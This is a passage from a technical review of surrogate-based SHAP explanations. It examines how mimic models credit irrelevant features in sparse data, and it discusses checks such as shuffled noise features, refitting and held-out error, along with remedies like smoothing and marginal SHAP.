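The methods could differ considerably on such a feature. Suppose the earlier model $f=10x_2$ has a training set of 15,379 rows, of which one has a noise value of 10 and the rest have ordinary values. For a new case near 10, a surrogate that relies on the one nearby row typically gives the noise feature 5 points of credit in either direction. The Gaussian method instead uses all the rows to estimate the correlation between the noise feature and $x_2$, which by chance will typically be about 0.008 rather than zero. At a noise value of 10, this correlation shifts the expected $x_2$ by 0.08 and the coalition value by 0.8, so the noise feature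 gets only about 0.4 points. However, the Gaussian assumption can make estimates worse on other data. On the red wine data, where most features are skewed, the Gaussian method scored 0.118, compared with 0.085 for the best surrogate.

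## Applied studies: models that copy a black box or a simulator

In applied work, "surrogate SHAP" often means calculating SHAP values on a mimic model trained on complete inputs, rather than using the masked-input method. This is convenient when the mimic is built from decision trees, because software can calculate SHAP values for trees quickly, whatever kind of model they copy.

Some commercial tools have built-in mimics. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard copies the customer's model with LightGBM, a library that builds ensembles of decision trees, and applies SHAP to the copy. Microsoft lists regulatory audits and fairness checks among the uses of its explanations. Arize, which sells software for monitoring models in use, offers the same combination. Its *Explainability FAQ* warns that the mimic may overfit when data are limited, and recommends sending at least 1,000 rows. Even a dataset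 of that size could have only one row in a sparse region.

Engineers and social scientists use surrogate models to replace simulators that are too slow to run thousands of times. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, find that the number of publications combining surrogates with explanation methods has grown noticeably since about 2018. They also warn that a surrogate adds its own uncertainty and hides how the simulator's inputs produce its outputs.

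### How a mimic comes to use an irrelevant feature

Call the black box $f$ and the mimic $g$, and let $e=g-f$ be the mimic's error. SHAP values are linear in the model, so

$$\phi_i(g)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(e).$$

For a noise feature, $\phi_i(f)$ is zero, so any credit comes from the mimic's error. Calculating SHAP values exactly or using marginal SHAP doesn't remove this credit, because the mimic uses the feature and the values correctly describe the mimic.

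The earlier model $f=10x_2$ shows how sparse data can cause the error. Suppose the mimic is a decision tree trained on 100 rows, including an outlier at (5, 3), where the black box returns 30. The tree first groups the rows by $x_2$. In the group with $x_2$ above 1.5, the outputs for the ordinary rows average about 20. The tree can fit the outlier better by separating it from these rows with a split on either feature. If the outlier has the largest $x_1$ and the largest $x_2$, both splits reduce the training error by the same amount, so the tree may split on $x_1$ even though $f$ doesn't depend on it.

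If the tree splits on $x_1$, marginal SHAP uses these coalition values to explain the outlier:

| Known features | Black box | Mimic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 0 |
| $x_1=5$ | 0 | 0.7 |
| $x_2=3$ | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

The irrelevant feature gets about 5.3 points and $x_2$ gets 24.7, instead of 0 and 30. The mimic's prediction for this row is exactly right, so comparing it with the original model's prediction would not reveal the error. More rows with a large $x_1$ and different values of $x_2$ would make the wrong split less likely.

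Unlike a masked-input surrogate, which has to predict the output with useful features hidden, a mimic receives every feature. Most black boxes also return the same output every time for the same input, so a mimic that follows the useful features closely has little variation left to fit with irrelevant ones. A mimic is more likely to credit irrelevant features when it is too coarse to follow the useful ones closely or when the original is a simulator with random outcomes.

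Correlated features create a further problem. If the black box uses income and the dataset also contains a near copy of income, a mimic can rely on the copy and lose almost no accuracy. Even marginal SHAP will then credit a feature that the black box does not use, which matters if the purpose is to audit which features it uses.

### Tree models with known irrelevant features

The clearest tests use tree models trained on recorded outcomes rather than on a black box's output. Recorded outcomes contain more randomness, so these tests may overstate the problem for a surrogate that copies a deterministic model.

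In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest on age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The ID has no bearing on survival, but SHAP still gave it some importance.

Loecher simulated 120 rows in which the outcome was independent of all five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. SHAP gave much more credit to the continuous feature and those with many categories, which give a tree more places to split and have fewer rows for each value. Loecher also simulated 1,000 rows with 50 features, of which five mattered, and let the trees grow until a leaf could hold a single row. SHAP ranked a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard because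 the relevant features all came from the ten with the fewest distinct values.

The forest could split on the ID, so the ID was not a missing feature. Crediting it therefore did not break SHAP's rule that a missing feature gets no credit, although Loecher concludes that it did. SHAP values can correctly describe how the forest depends on the ID and still mislead anyone who takes that dependence as a fact about survival. Likewise, SHAP values computed on a mimic can be correct for the mimic and still mislead anyone who applies them to the black box it copies.

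*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found that SHAP's bias in selecting features grew with tree depth. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) links the bias to features with many distinct values, which can create small or unstable leaves.

### Local surrogates on synthetic data

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, report that explainers based on surrogates overrate irrelevant variables. They generated 24 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two features. In half, the label was the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two features, so both mattered equally. In the other half, it was the negation (NOT) of the first feature, so the second was irrelevant unless correlated with the first. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1 and flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels.

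The surrogates in this finding are LIME and a similar method called LSurro. Both fit a simple model around one case to approximate the original model nearby, then read each feature's importance from the simple model. Neither calculates SHAP values for a mimic. On the NOT datasets, they gave the two features comparable importance, although the correct shares are 1 and 0 when the features are independent. Ayad and colleagues recommend avoiding both methods when a dataset may contain irrelevant variables.

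This result provides little evidence about sparse data. Every dataset had 1,000 rows, which is enough to cover two features well. LIME can also query the original model at as many new points as it needs, so a shortage of rows is an unlikely cause of its error. The scale of the correct answers is also questionable, because the study's formula for noisy labels multiplies the true importance by the share of labels flipped, so importance would rise with noise. The study rescaled the two importances to sum to 1, which removes this problem from the comparison but hides cases where neither feature matters.

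Their results for the fitted models are more relevant to mimics. These importances measure how much each feature's splits improve the fit, and they aren't SHAP values. The table shows the NOT datasets with independent features.

| Labels flipped | Forest's accuracy | Forest's importance for the irrelevant feature | Single tree's importance for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| A quarter | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
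| Half | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the forest classifies every test case correctly but still uses the irrelevant feature, probably because random forests usually consider only some of the features at each split. With two features, many splits would have only the irrelevant one available. A random forest trained to mimic a black box could therefore copy its decisions perfectly and still credit an irrelevant feature. In the last row, the labels are random, so the importances reflect only chance patterns.

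### Sixteen mimics of one simulator

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) compares surrogate models of a simulator based on Thomas Schelling's model of urban segregation. Agents of different types live on a square grid and move if they are unhappy with their neighbors. A run ends when nobody moves or after 1,000 steps. The inputs are the number of agent types (two to five), the population density, the agents' intolerance, how far they can see and the size of the grid. The surrogates predict whether a run will settle and how dispersed the agents will be at the end, a measure called sparsity.

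The simulator is random, so the researchers ran each of 200 input configurations five times. They trained the mimics on 50 configurations and tested them on the other 150. They chose the configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly along each input but can't cover many combinations of input values with so few points. Splitting each of the five inputs into a low and a high half gives 32 combinations, with fewer than two training configurations each on average. With three levels per input, there are 243 combinations, most of which contain no training configurations.

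The 16 mimics included tree ensembles, neural networks, polynomials, nearest neighbors and Gaussian processes, which interpolate smoothly between training points. Sparsity averaged about 7.6 over all runs. The typical (root-mean-square) error on test runs ranged from 4.3 for TabPFN to 11.8 for nearest neighbors, so even the best mimic often made large errors.

Saves and colleagues scored how well each pair of surrogate models agreed on the SHAP ranking of the inputs. The surrogates fall into two groups, and agreement is high within each group and lower between them. The paper plots the scores but does not list them.

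| Group | Mimics | Mean error for sparsity | Inputs with more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gaussian process, radial basis functions, linear and quadratic regression, random forest, TabPFN | 7.1 | Intolerance for settling, density for sparsity |
| Second | The other ten, including nearest neighbors, neural networks and gradient boosting | 10.3 | Density for settling, grid size for sparsity |

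They conclude that in most cases the explanations "characterize the surrogate rather than the underlying Schelling model". For example, the nearest-neighbor mimic averages the 15 closest runs, which come from only three configurations because each configuration has five runs. Changing any input can change which three are closest, and this mimic's SHAP values made most inputs look important.

Poor accuracy explains only part of the disagreement between groups. Mimics that made similar predictions also tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. But the Gaussian process and the single decision tree fell into different groups even though they had almost the same error for sparsity, 8.22 and 8.34.

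The study also reports that SHAP values varied more between mimics where data were sparse. One would expect this if sparse data cause the error, but the supporting plot shows SHAP values against each input, not against the number of nearby configurations. The sampling design also avoids large differences in coverage along any single input. Some of the variation could come from the simulator, whose sparsity results are more random at low population densities.

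In a second case from the same study, Saves and colleagues had more success copying an aircraft-design simulator with 12 inputs from 300 simulated designs. These designs covered a far smaller share of the possible combinations than the segregation study did, but the simulator is deterministic, and the mimic's error on 700 other designs was 1.42%. Four inputs had less than 1% of the importance. A few hundred rows can therefore be enough for an accurate mimic if the simulator's response is easy to interpolate.

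*Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) provides similar evidence from a function known to have 250 active inputs and 250 inert ones. It used Bayesian additive regression trees, which sum many small trees, to copy the function, and the estimated Shapley effects of the inert inputs centered on zero. Shapley effects measure each input's share of the output's variance over all cases, so the test could miss errors in a small sparse region.

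### When nobody knows the true importance

The segregation study can show that mimics disagree, but not which of them is right. If one mimic gives grid size a large SHAP value and another gives it a small one, the first may have found a real local effect or fitted noise. All 16 mimics were trained on the same 50 configurations, so they could also agree because they fitted the same chance pattern in those runs.

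*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) uses surrogate models to find the simulator parameters that best reproduce a set of data, then calculates SHAP values for the best-performing surrogate. The researchers generated the data with known parameters, so they could measure how accurately the method recovered those parameters, but they had no correct SHAP values to check the explanations against.

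A close match between a mimic's predictions and the original's is only partial evidence that the two rely on the same inputs and patterns. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones and found that models with similar predictions could differ sharply in which inputs mattered. Those models weren't trained to copy each other, so a purpose-built mimic might do better. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models could match a neural network's predictions closely and still miss the patterns that made the network more accurate than simpler alternatives. In several cases, the simple models trained to match the network predicted the real outcomes less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data.

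The direct solution is to calculate SHAP values from the simulator itself. Saves and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding, because each explanation can require thousands of runs. With five inputs, there are 30 coalitions besides the full and empty ones. Filling in the unknown inputs 100 times for each coalition would take 3,000 runs. Their 1,000 runs took about a day and a half, so one explanation would take four or five days. An analyst couldn't explain every case this way, but could still check one or two important ones.

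## Checks that can detect the error

An analyst who sees a high SHAP value for an unexpected feature rarely knows the correct value, so a useful check must work without knowing that value. Researchers have published some checks, mostly for other kinds of SHAP. The rest follow from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested them on surrogates.

| Check | Extra training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add an artificial noise feature | One surrogate per draw | Published for feature selection |
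| Count nearby training rows | None | Follows from the variance formula |
| Measure held-out error in the sparse region | None, or a few surrogates | Published as an overall average; the regional version follows from the theory |
| Refit on different data | One surrogate per refit | Published for tree models |
| Compare with marginal SHAP | None | Follows from the definitions |

The outlier from Zhao and colleagues can serve as a test case for all five checks. The model is $10x_2$, the dataset has 100 rows, and the row to explain is (5, 1). The surrogate gives each feature 5 points, although $x_1$ should get none. Assume that the surrogate fits extreme values of $x_1$ individually and is accurate otherwise, and that the row with the next-largest $x_1$ (2.5) has a prediction of −8.

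### Adding an artificial noise feature

The analyst adds a feature known to be noise, retrains the surrogate and measures how much credit the new feature gets. The correct amount is zero because the original model never receives this feature. The new feature should have the same rare values as the suspect feature, which is easiest to arrange by shuffling a copy of the suspect feature's column.

In the test case, shuffling moves the value 5 to another row, say one with a prediction of −12. The surrogate memorizes that row as well, and the shuffled copy gets −6, half the gap between the prediction and the average. The suspect feature also got half the gap in its own row, so its credit is no larger than noise with the same values would receive. This comparison uses the row where the copy is extreme. In the row (5, 1), the copy now has an ordinary value and gets almost nothing, which an analyst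 could mistake for evidence that the error is absent.

A single shuffle may put the 5 on a row whose prediction is close to average, where even a memorized feature gets no credit. Repeating the shuffle solves this and gives a significance test. If the suspect feature is noise, it has at most a $1/(l+1)$ chance of getting a larger share than all $l$ shuffled copies, so 19 copies give a test at the 5% level. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) uses this rate to check the calibration of its feature-selection method. The test requires training 19 surrogates, or fewer if several copies share one.

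Published methods that use artificial features to decide which real features to keep give the artificial feature to the prediction model itself, unlike the check described here. *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds one random feature, uniform between −1 and 1, and refits the model at least ten times. It keeps the features that consistently get more credit than the random one on held-out rows. In simulations with 5,000 rows, it found every informative feature in datasets with up to 250 features, half of them informative, and kept few noise features. On five real datasets, it took between 34 seconds and eight minutes on a laptop. But a uniform feature has no rare values, so it can't reveal a problem that occurs only at extremes.

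*LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) adds five artificial features and uses the one with the most credit in each refit as the benchmark. With only one artificial feature, as many as 15 noise features had passed the test. One of the five has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the most extreme of 1,000 draws typically has a magnitude of around 900.

BorutaShap, an earlier tool for tree models, makes a shuffled copy of every feature and requires a real feature to score higher than the highest-scoring copy. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) also prefers shuffled copies to synthetic noise, because noise can differ from real features in scale, skewness or number of distinct values, which distorts importance scores. The choice may matter little for ordinary feature selection. *When Features Beat Noise* replaced Gaussian noise with shuffled copies and found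 little change in test scores, although its method kept nine features instead of six on credit-card fraud data and six instead of seven on student performance data.

All these methods average the credit over many rows, which would hide an error confined to a sparse region. To find such an error, the analyst has to average over the rare rows alone.

The check measures how much credit noise could get, but it doesn't prove that the suspect is noise. A feature with real information at its extreme values could get the same amount. Shuffling also removes any relationship between the suspect and the other features. If large values of the suspect, $x_1$, usually occurred with large values of another feature, $x_3$, the suspect would have more close neighbors than its copy when both features are known, and the copy would overstate the error.

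### Counting nearby training rows

The reliability of a coalition value depends on how many training rows lie close to the known values, so the most direct check is to count them. The analyst counts the rows, other than the one being explained, that lie within a chosen distance of those values, first for the suspect feature alone and then for that feature together with others. This takes one pass through the data per coalition and no training. In the test case, no other row lies within 2 of $x_1=5$, while about five lie within 0.1 of $x_2=1$.

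The right distance depends on the surrogate. In a tree, the relevant rows are those in the same leaf, and each original row should count once, however many masked copies of it the leaf contains. For a surrogate that averages rows with weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, the effective number of rows is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

Two rows with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 count as about 1.5 equally weighted rows. A neural network doesn't assign weights to rows, so the analyst can only try several distances and see whether the conclusion changes.

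Related rows inflate the count. The bike data have one row per hour, so one unusually hot day can supply 24 rows that all describe the same day's weather. A low count also shows only that an error is possible, because a surrogate that smooths heavily might still return the correct value at $x_1=5$ by averaging over distant rows.

A related warning sign is epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. The usual measure is how much several versions of the model disagree. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested it on four tabular datasets with five kinds of model. They altered the inputs slightly and compared the feature rankings before and after. Where epistemic uncertainty was high, explanations were less stable and reflected the model's behavior less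 faithfully. Estimating the uncertainty takes little computation, for example 50 runs of a neural network, whereas some explanation methods need thousands. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes withholding SHAP explanations for highly uncertain rows and telling the user that the model lacks training there.

Both studies measure uncertainty in the original model, which receives the complete row. That uncertainty can be low even if the surrogate has almost no data for one of the row's coalitions. In the test case, retrained versions of the original model might all predict 10 for the outlier. To measure the surrogate's uncertainty, an analyst would need to train several surrogates and measure how much their predictions differ for each coalition. Stable explanations can also be wrong, since an irrelevant feature could get the same undeserved credit in every new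 case near $x_1=5$.

### Classifying rows as real or artificial

Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real rows in the training set from artificial ones. They made each artificial row by keeping some features of a real row and replacing the others with uniformly random values. The classifier's score estimates the probability that a row is real, and they counted a row as unrealistic if its score was below 0.3.

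One way to assess structural bias is to use a classifier to check how often other versions of SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs. For marginal SHAP, the classifier flagged 54% of the spliced rows on Bike Sharing and 45% on Census Income.

The score might also seem useful as a warning of sparse data, but it compares two densities. Let $p$ be the density of real rows at some point and $q$ the density of artificial rows. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, its ideal score is

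$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

A real row can therefore be very rare and still get a high score, as long as similar artificial rows are rarer still.

A noise feature $z$ can even drop out of the score completely. Suppose that the artificial rows take their replacement values from other real rows, as marginal SHAP does. Then $z$ has the same distribution in both kinds of row and is independent of the remaining features $r$ in both. The ideal score is

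$$\frac{p(r)\,p(z)}{p(r)\,p(z)+q(r)\,p(z)}=\frac{p(r)}{p(r)+q(r)},$$

which is the same however rare the value of $z$ is. In the test case both features are independent, so recombining them produces rows with the same distribution as the real ones. The ideal score is then ½ everywhere, including at the outlier.

With uniform replacement values, artificial rows are common in the sparse region, and the ideal score at (5, 1) is close to zero. This version would catch the outlier unless a flexible classifier had trained on it and memorized it as real, so the classifier should score only rows it did not train on. Zhao and colleagues found that real test rows scored much like real training rows, but they don't report trying the classifier on their noise feature with rare values.

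### Held-out error in the sparse region

Frye et al. and Olsen et al. averaged the squared error over all test rows, but an analyst can average it over the sparse region alone. However, nobody knows how much error a perfect surrogate would have there.

A paired comparison avoids this difficulty. Let $R$ be the held-out rows where the suspect feature $z$ has a rare value. For a coalition $S$ without $z$, calculate how much the surrogate's error changes when it also receives $z$:

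$$D(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x)-g(x_{S\cup\{z\}})\bigr)^2-\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse on average. Apart from chance, $D(S)$ would therefore be zero or negative for a perfect surrogate, and exactly zero if $z$ is noise. A clearly positive value means the surrogate predicts worse when it is given $z$, so its values in the region must be wrong.

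The rows must be held out. On the training row (5, 1), the memorizing surrogate has a squared error of 0 when given $x_1$ and 100 when given no features, so $D$ is −100 and the noise feature looks very informative. Yeh and colleagues identified this weakness, which arises because a surrogate can reach a low training loss by reproducing the training rows.

If the analyst leaves out the outlier and retrains the surrogate, it uses the next row and returns −8 for $x_1=5$. The squared error is 324, so $D$ is 224, which correctly indicates a fault. But if the next row's prediction had been between 0 and 20, the squared error would have been below 100 and the surrogate would have passed. For predictions with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, that happens 48% of the time.

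Reliable results need many held-out rows. Suppose that $z$ is noise and that the surrogate, given only $z$, returns the average of $k$ training predictions. If the predictions have variance $\sigma^2$, the typical value of $D$ is $\sigma^2/k$, but the value for a single held-out row varies by about $2\sigma^2/\sqrt k$. $D$ therefore reaches twice its standard error at about $16k$ held-out rows, which is 16 rows for $k=1$ and 240 for $k=15$. The Bike Sharing test set would have only about two rows with a rare noise value.

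An analyst can assign rare values of an artificial noise feature to any number of held-out rows, because the feature is constructed to be independent of everything else. The analyst can't do this with a real feature suspected of being irrelevant, but cross-validation helps somewhat. It repeatedly retrains the surrogate with a different part of the data left out, so each rare row is held out once.

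### Refitting on different data

If a feature's credit depends on a few rows that are in the training data by chance, a surrogate trained on other rows will probably give it different credit. Removing the outlier from the training data changes the credit for $x_1$ from 5 to −4 and the credit for $x_2$ from 5 to 14.

One simple check is to split the data in half, train a surrogate on each half and explain the same case with both. For a noise feature in a new case, the two credits typically differ by $\sigma/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of nearby rows in the full dataset. A surrogate trained on the full dataset typically has an error half that size. Halving the difference therefore gives a rough estimate of that error, though a single pair of surrogates may agree by chance.

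Bootstrapping, which draws new datasets of the same size with replacement, gives more comparisons but requires more training. Any given row is missing from about 37% of the resamples. In the test case, the other 63% would contain the outlier and again credit $x_1$ with 5 points, so the median credit would still be 5, but the spread of the results would reveal the problem. Neither design detects structural bias, because surrogates with the same limitation tend to make the same error on every sample.

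Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, turned this comparison into a correction. Loecher trains one forest on each half of the data and uses both to calculate marginal SHAP values for the rows in one half. For each feature, a linear regression uses the values from the forest that trained on those rows to predict the values from the forest that didn't. Loecher then multiplies the first set of values by the regression's slope. If a feature's credit doesn't carry over from one forest to the other, the slope is close to zero and the credit nearly disappears.

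In a simulation with 240 rows and one informative feature among five, the regression explained 91% of the variation for the informative feature and at most 5% for any other. In 100 runs of a 2,000-row version of the earlier 50-feature simulation, the correction raised the chance of ranking a relevant feature above an irrelevant one from 66% to 89%. In the Titanic data, the passenger ID had the second-largest SHAP value for one passenger, and the correction made it negligible.

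*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, from October 2026, repeated the 50-feature simulation and found that the correction made the ranking slightly worse, scoring 79% against 82% for ordinary SHAP. However, it used only five repetitions. Leaf size may also explain the difference from Loecher's result. Loecher allowed leaves with a single row, while the 2026 study describes forests with at least five rows per leaf. Larger leaves reduce overfitting, which would leave less for the correction to fix.

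Loecher presents the method as usable with any model but tested it only on forests, which themselves use the irrelevant features. With surrogate SHAP, the surrogate changes but the original model doesn't, so if the explanations differ, at least one is wrong.

The correction also includes a rescaling step that restores the SHAP values' original total. If the slopes over many rows were 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, the correction would first change the test case's credits from 5 and 5 to 0 and 5, and rescaling would then give the correct 0 and 10. But the correction uses one slope per feature for the whole dataset. A useful feature that gets consistent credit at ordinary values will have a slope near 1, so an error at one of its rare values will remain.

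### Intervals around SHAP values

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* also proposes a method that avoids retraining. It keeps the structure of a tree fixed and asks how far a SHAP value could move if the training data had a few more rows with unknown outcomes. For a leaf with $N$ rows, $n$ of them in the class being predicted, adding $m$ such rows allows any leaf value between

$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

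If a leaf has one row, which belongs to the class, adding two rows can put the proportion in the class anywhere from 0.33 to 1. If a leaf has 1,000 rows, half of them in the class, adding two keeps the proportion between 0.499 and 0.501. For each end of the interval, the method distributes the extra rows among the leaves in whatever way moves the SHAP value furthest in that direction.

The researchers compared the intervals with the range of SHAP values over 100 bootstrap refits on four datasets. The correlation, calculated across the features of each row and then averaged over rows, was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests. The intervals therefore indicate which features of a row have unstable credit, but the test doesn't show whether the intervals identify the rows in sparse regions. The method also can't account for splits that would change if the tree were retrained.

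The same calculation could apply to a surrogate built from trees, because its coalition values are also leaf averages. If predictions in the test case lie between −30 and 30, and two extra rows both fall in the outlier's leaf, the value for $x_1$ alone could be anywhere from −16.7 to 23.3, and the credit for $x_1$ anywhere from −8.3 to 11.7. The interval for the credit includes zero, so the credit of 5 is unreliable. The method doesn't apply to a neural surrogate, because it has no leaves.

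Ordinary confidence intervals can mislead here because they often cover a different source of error. *The Explanation Game* (2019) calculates intervals for the error from sampling feature orders and reference rows. The test case has only four coalitions, so software can evaluate them all. The sampling error is then zero, and such an interval would shrink to the wrong value, 5.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) constructs an interval that contains a new row's Shapley value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The interval is the same for every row, so the values for a region with 0.1% of the rows could all lie outside it. The probability applies to the values that the method calculates, whether or not they are correct. The paper warns that a narrow interval around zero isn't sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative.

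The intervals for average importance in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* account for error in the estimated conditional distribution. In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the correct value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals contained it only 73% of the time for one and 68% for the other. Intervals for a single row are harder to construct, because the calculation has to concentrate on data near that row or divide by the density there, which is close to zero in a sparse region. The paper's theory also assumes the density never falls below some positive minimum.

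### Comparing with marginal SHAP

Marginal SHAP gives no credit to a feature that the original model doesn't use, and it requires no training. For the row (5, 1), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and about 10 to $x_2$. If a feature gets no credit from marginal SHAP but high credit from the surrogate-based method, either the feature is related to features that the model uses or the surrogate has made an error.

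The first explanation can account for a large difference. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* simulated the model $2x_1+x_3$ with an unused feature, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.8. The correct average importance of $x_2$ was 1.28 under the conditional version and 0 under the marginal one. Across 60 datasets, $x_2$ was significant every time with the conditional method and 5% of the time with the marginal method. Both methods assigned almost no importance to truly irrelevant features.

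An independence test helps distinguish between the two explanations. The analyst can train one model to predict the suspect feature from all the other features together and another to predict a shuffled copy of it, then check whether the first does better on held-out rows. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) links the Shapley formula more directly to conditional independence tests and provides a p-value for a feature's contribution to a given coalition.

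Such a test can miss a dependence that is weak overall but important at extreme values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected value of $x_2$ at $x_1=5$ would be $5\rho$, the coalition value would be $50\rho$, and the correct credit for $x_1$ would be $25\rho$. A correlation of 0.2 would therefore justify all 5 points. With 100 rows, a standard test at the 5% level would miss that correlation about half the time. With 10,000 rows and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.02, which limits the justified credit to about half a point in either direction.

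If all the features are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP are the same, so the comparison can test the credit for every feature. It can then reveal errors in the credit for useful features even when the noise feature correctly gets 0. If features are dependent, an analyst can't tell how much of a difference is error, especially for features that the model uses.

A dependence could also exist only at extreme values of $x_1$. The dataset has just one row there, so no statistical test can distinguish such a dependence from chance. The analyst would need more rows with a large $x_1$, or outside knowledge of what produces such rows.

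## Ways to limit the error, and what they cost

An analyst who can't collect more rows with a large $x_1$ can make the surrogate depend less on any single row, or switch to a version of SHAP that needs no surrogate. These remedies reduce the credit for noise features, but most also hide real information or no longer measure everything conditional SHAP is meant to measure.

### Making the surrogate smoother

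A smaller network, a stronger penalty on large weights, earlier stopping and a larger minimum leaf size make it harder for a surrogate to fit isolated rows, but also harder to follow real changes in the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between observation bias and structural bias, and note that the right amount of smoothing is unclear.

The effect of minimum leaf size is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a tree surrogate is trained on 10,000 rows with two independent standard normal features, and a new case has $x_1=3.7$, near the top of the range. If the model is $10x_2$, then $x_1$ is irrelevant and any credit it gets is observation bias. If the model is $10x_1+10x_2$, the correct credit for $x_1$ is 37. But the outermost leaf averages over rows with smaller $x_1$, so some of that credit goes to $x_2$. The table assumes that this leaf has exactly the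 minimum number of rows and that the surrogate is accurate when $x_2$ is known.

| Minimum leaf | Typical credit for $x_1$ if the model ignores it | Credit that $x_1$ loses if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rows (0.1%) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 rows (1%) | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 rows (10%) | 0.2 | 9.7 |

With a hundred times as many rows and the same percentages, the errors in the middle column would be a tenth as large, while those in the last column would stay the same. With a fixed minimum of 100 rows, more data instead removes the loss for a useful feature, but a noise feature keeps its typical credit of 0.5. The minimum should therefore grow with the dataset, but more slowly.

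A penalty on large weights can increase the error, because it also pulls the surrogate's correct outputs toward the overall average. Suppose the model is $10x_2$, the prediction is 10, and the surrogate ignores the noise feature $x_1$ but returns only 5 when $x_2$ is known. Because the full coalition's value comes from the original model, $x_1$ gets a credit of 2.5, half of the missing 5 points. That is about twice the typical credit from an unpenalized surrogate that averages over 15 nearby rows. Using the surrogate for the full coalition too would remove this credit, but the analyst would have to report the missing 5 points as unexplained.

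Zhao and colleagues left methods that reduce both biases to future work. Zhao's 2025 doctoral thesis at Concordia University reports that its refinement methods make explanations substantially more informative. But reducing structural bias alone could produce that improvement, so it doesn't establish that noise features get less credit in sparse regions.

### Adding rows to the sparse region

More rows reduce observation bias without adding structural bias, but halving the typical error takes four times as many nearby rows. Copying existing rows doesn't help, because the copies contain no new information.

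New rows added to the surrogate's training data don't need known outcomes, because the surrogate's targets are the original model's predictions. A bank that must wait years to learn whether borrowers default can add this month's applicants immediately.

Collecting only rows with the rare value is faster, but it can distort the estimated values of other coalitions. Suppose a rare value adds 20 points to the prediction and occurs in 10 of 10,000 rows. Adding 990 more rows with that value raises their share from 0.1% to 9%, and the average prediction rises by about 1.8 points. Giving each rare row a weight of 1/100 in training corrects the average. The surrogate can still use all 1,000 rare rows to estimate values within the region, although a strong penalty may make it fit these rows poorly because their weights are so small.

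If no more real rows exist, the analyst can make artificial ones by copying ordinary rows, changing $x_1$ to 5 and running the original model on them. With $k$ real rows and $c$ artificial ones, a surrogate that averages over all of them returns

$$\frac{k\,\bar f_{\text{real}}+c\,\bar f_{\text{artificial}}}{k+c},$$

where each $\bar f$ is the average prediction for that group. The second average is the value that marginal SHAP would use, so adding artificial rows moves the explanation toward marginal SHAP.

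In Zhao and colleagues' example with the outlier at (5, 1), adding 99 artificial rows made from the other 99 rows would lower the value for $x_1=5$ from 10 to about 0. The credit for $x_1$ would fall from 5 to 0, which is correct if the features are independent. If their correlation were 0.2, the correct credit would be 5, and adding the artificial rows would wrongly remove it.

### Leaving out features that the model ignores

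An analyst who knows that the original model never uses a feature can leave it out of the surrogate. The feature then can't get any credit or take any from the others. In the outlier example, this leaves only $x_2$, which correctly gets all 10 points.

Leaving features the model does not use out of the explanation changes what it measures. Chen and colleagues calculated conditional SHAP values for their mortality model twice, once with its four input features and once with body mass index added. Adding body mass index changed the credit given to the other features. Leaving it out hides the fact that it carries information about the prediction. In the same way, an explanation could hide the influence of a sensitive feature that a developer had excluded from a model but that the model could still infer from other features. Chen and colleagues note that analysts can look for such proxies by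 checking correlations directly, so the loss may be acceptable in an audit.

Leaving out the suspect feature fails as a remedy if the model uses that feature even slightly. Suppose the model is $10x_2+0.1x_1$. The correct credit for $x_1$ at (5, 1) is then 0.5, but a surrogate that memorizes the outlier gives it 5.5. Leaving $x_1$ out would also discard its real effect. Flexible models often make some use of irrelevant features.

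### Marginal and baseline SHAP

Marginal SHAP and baseline SHAP give zero to any feature the model ignores, regardless of dataset size. Their weaknesses appear when features are related.

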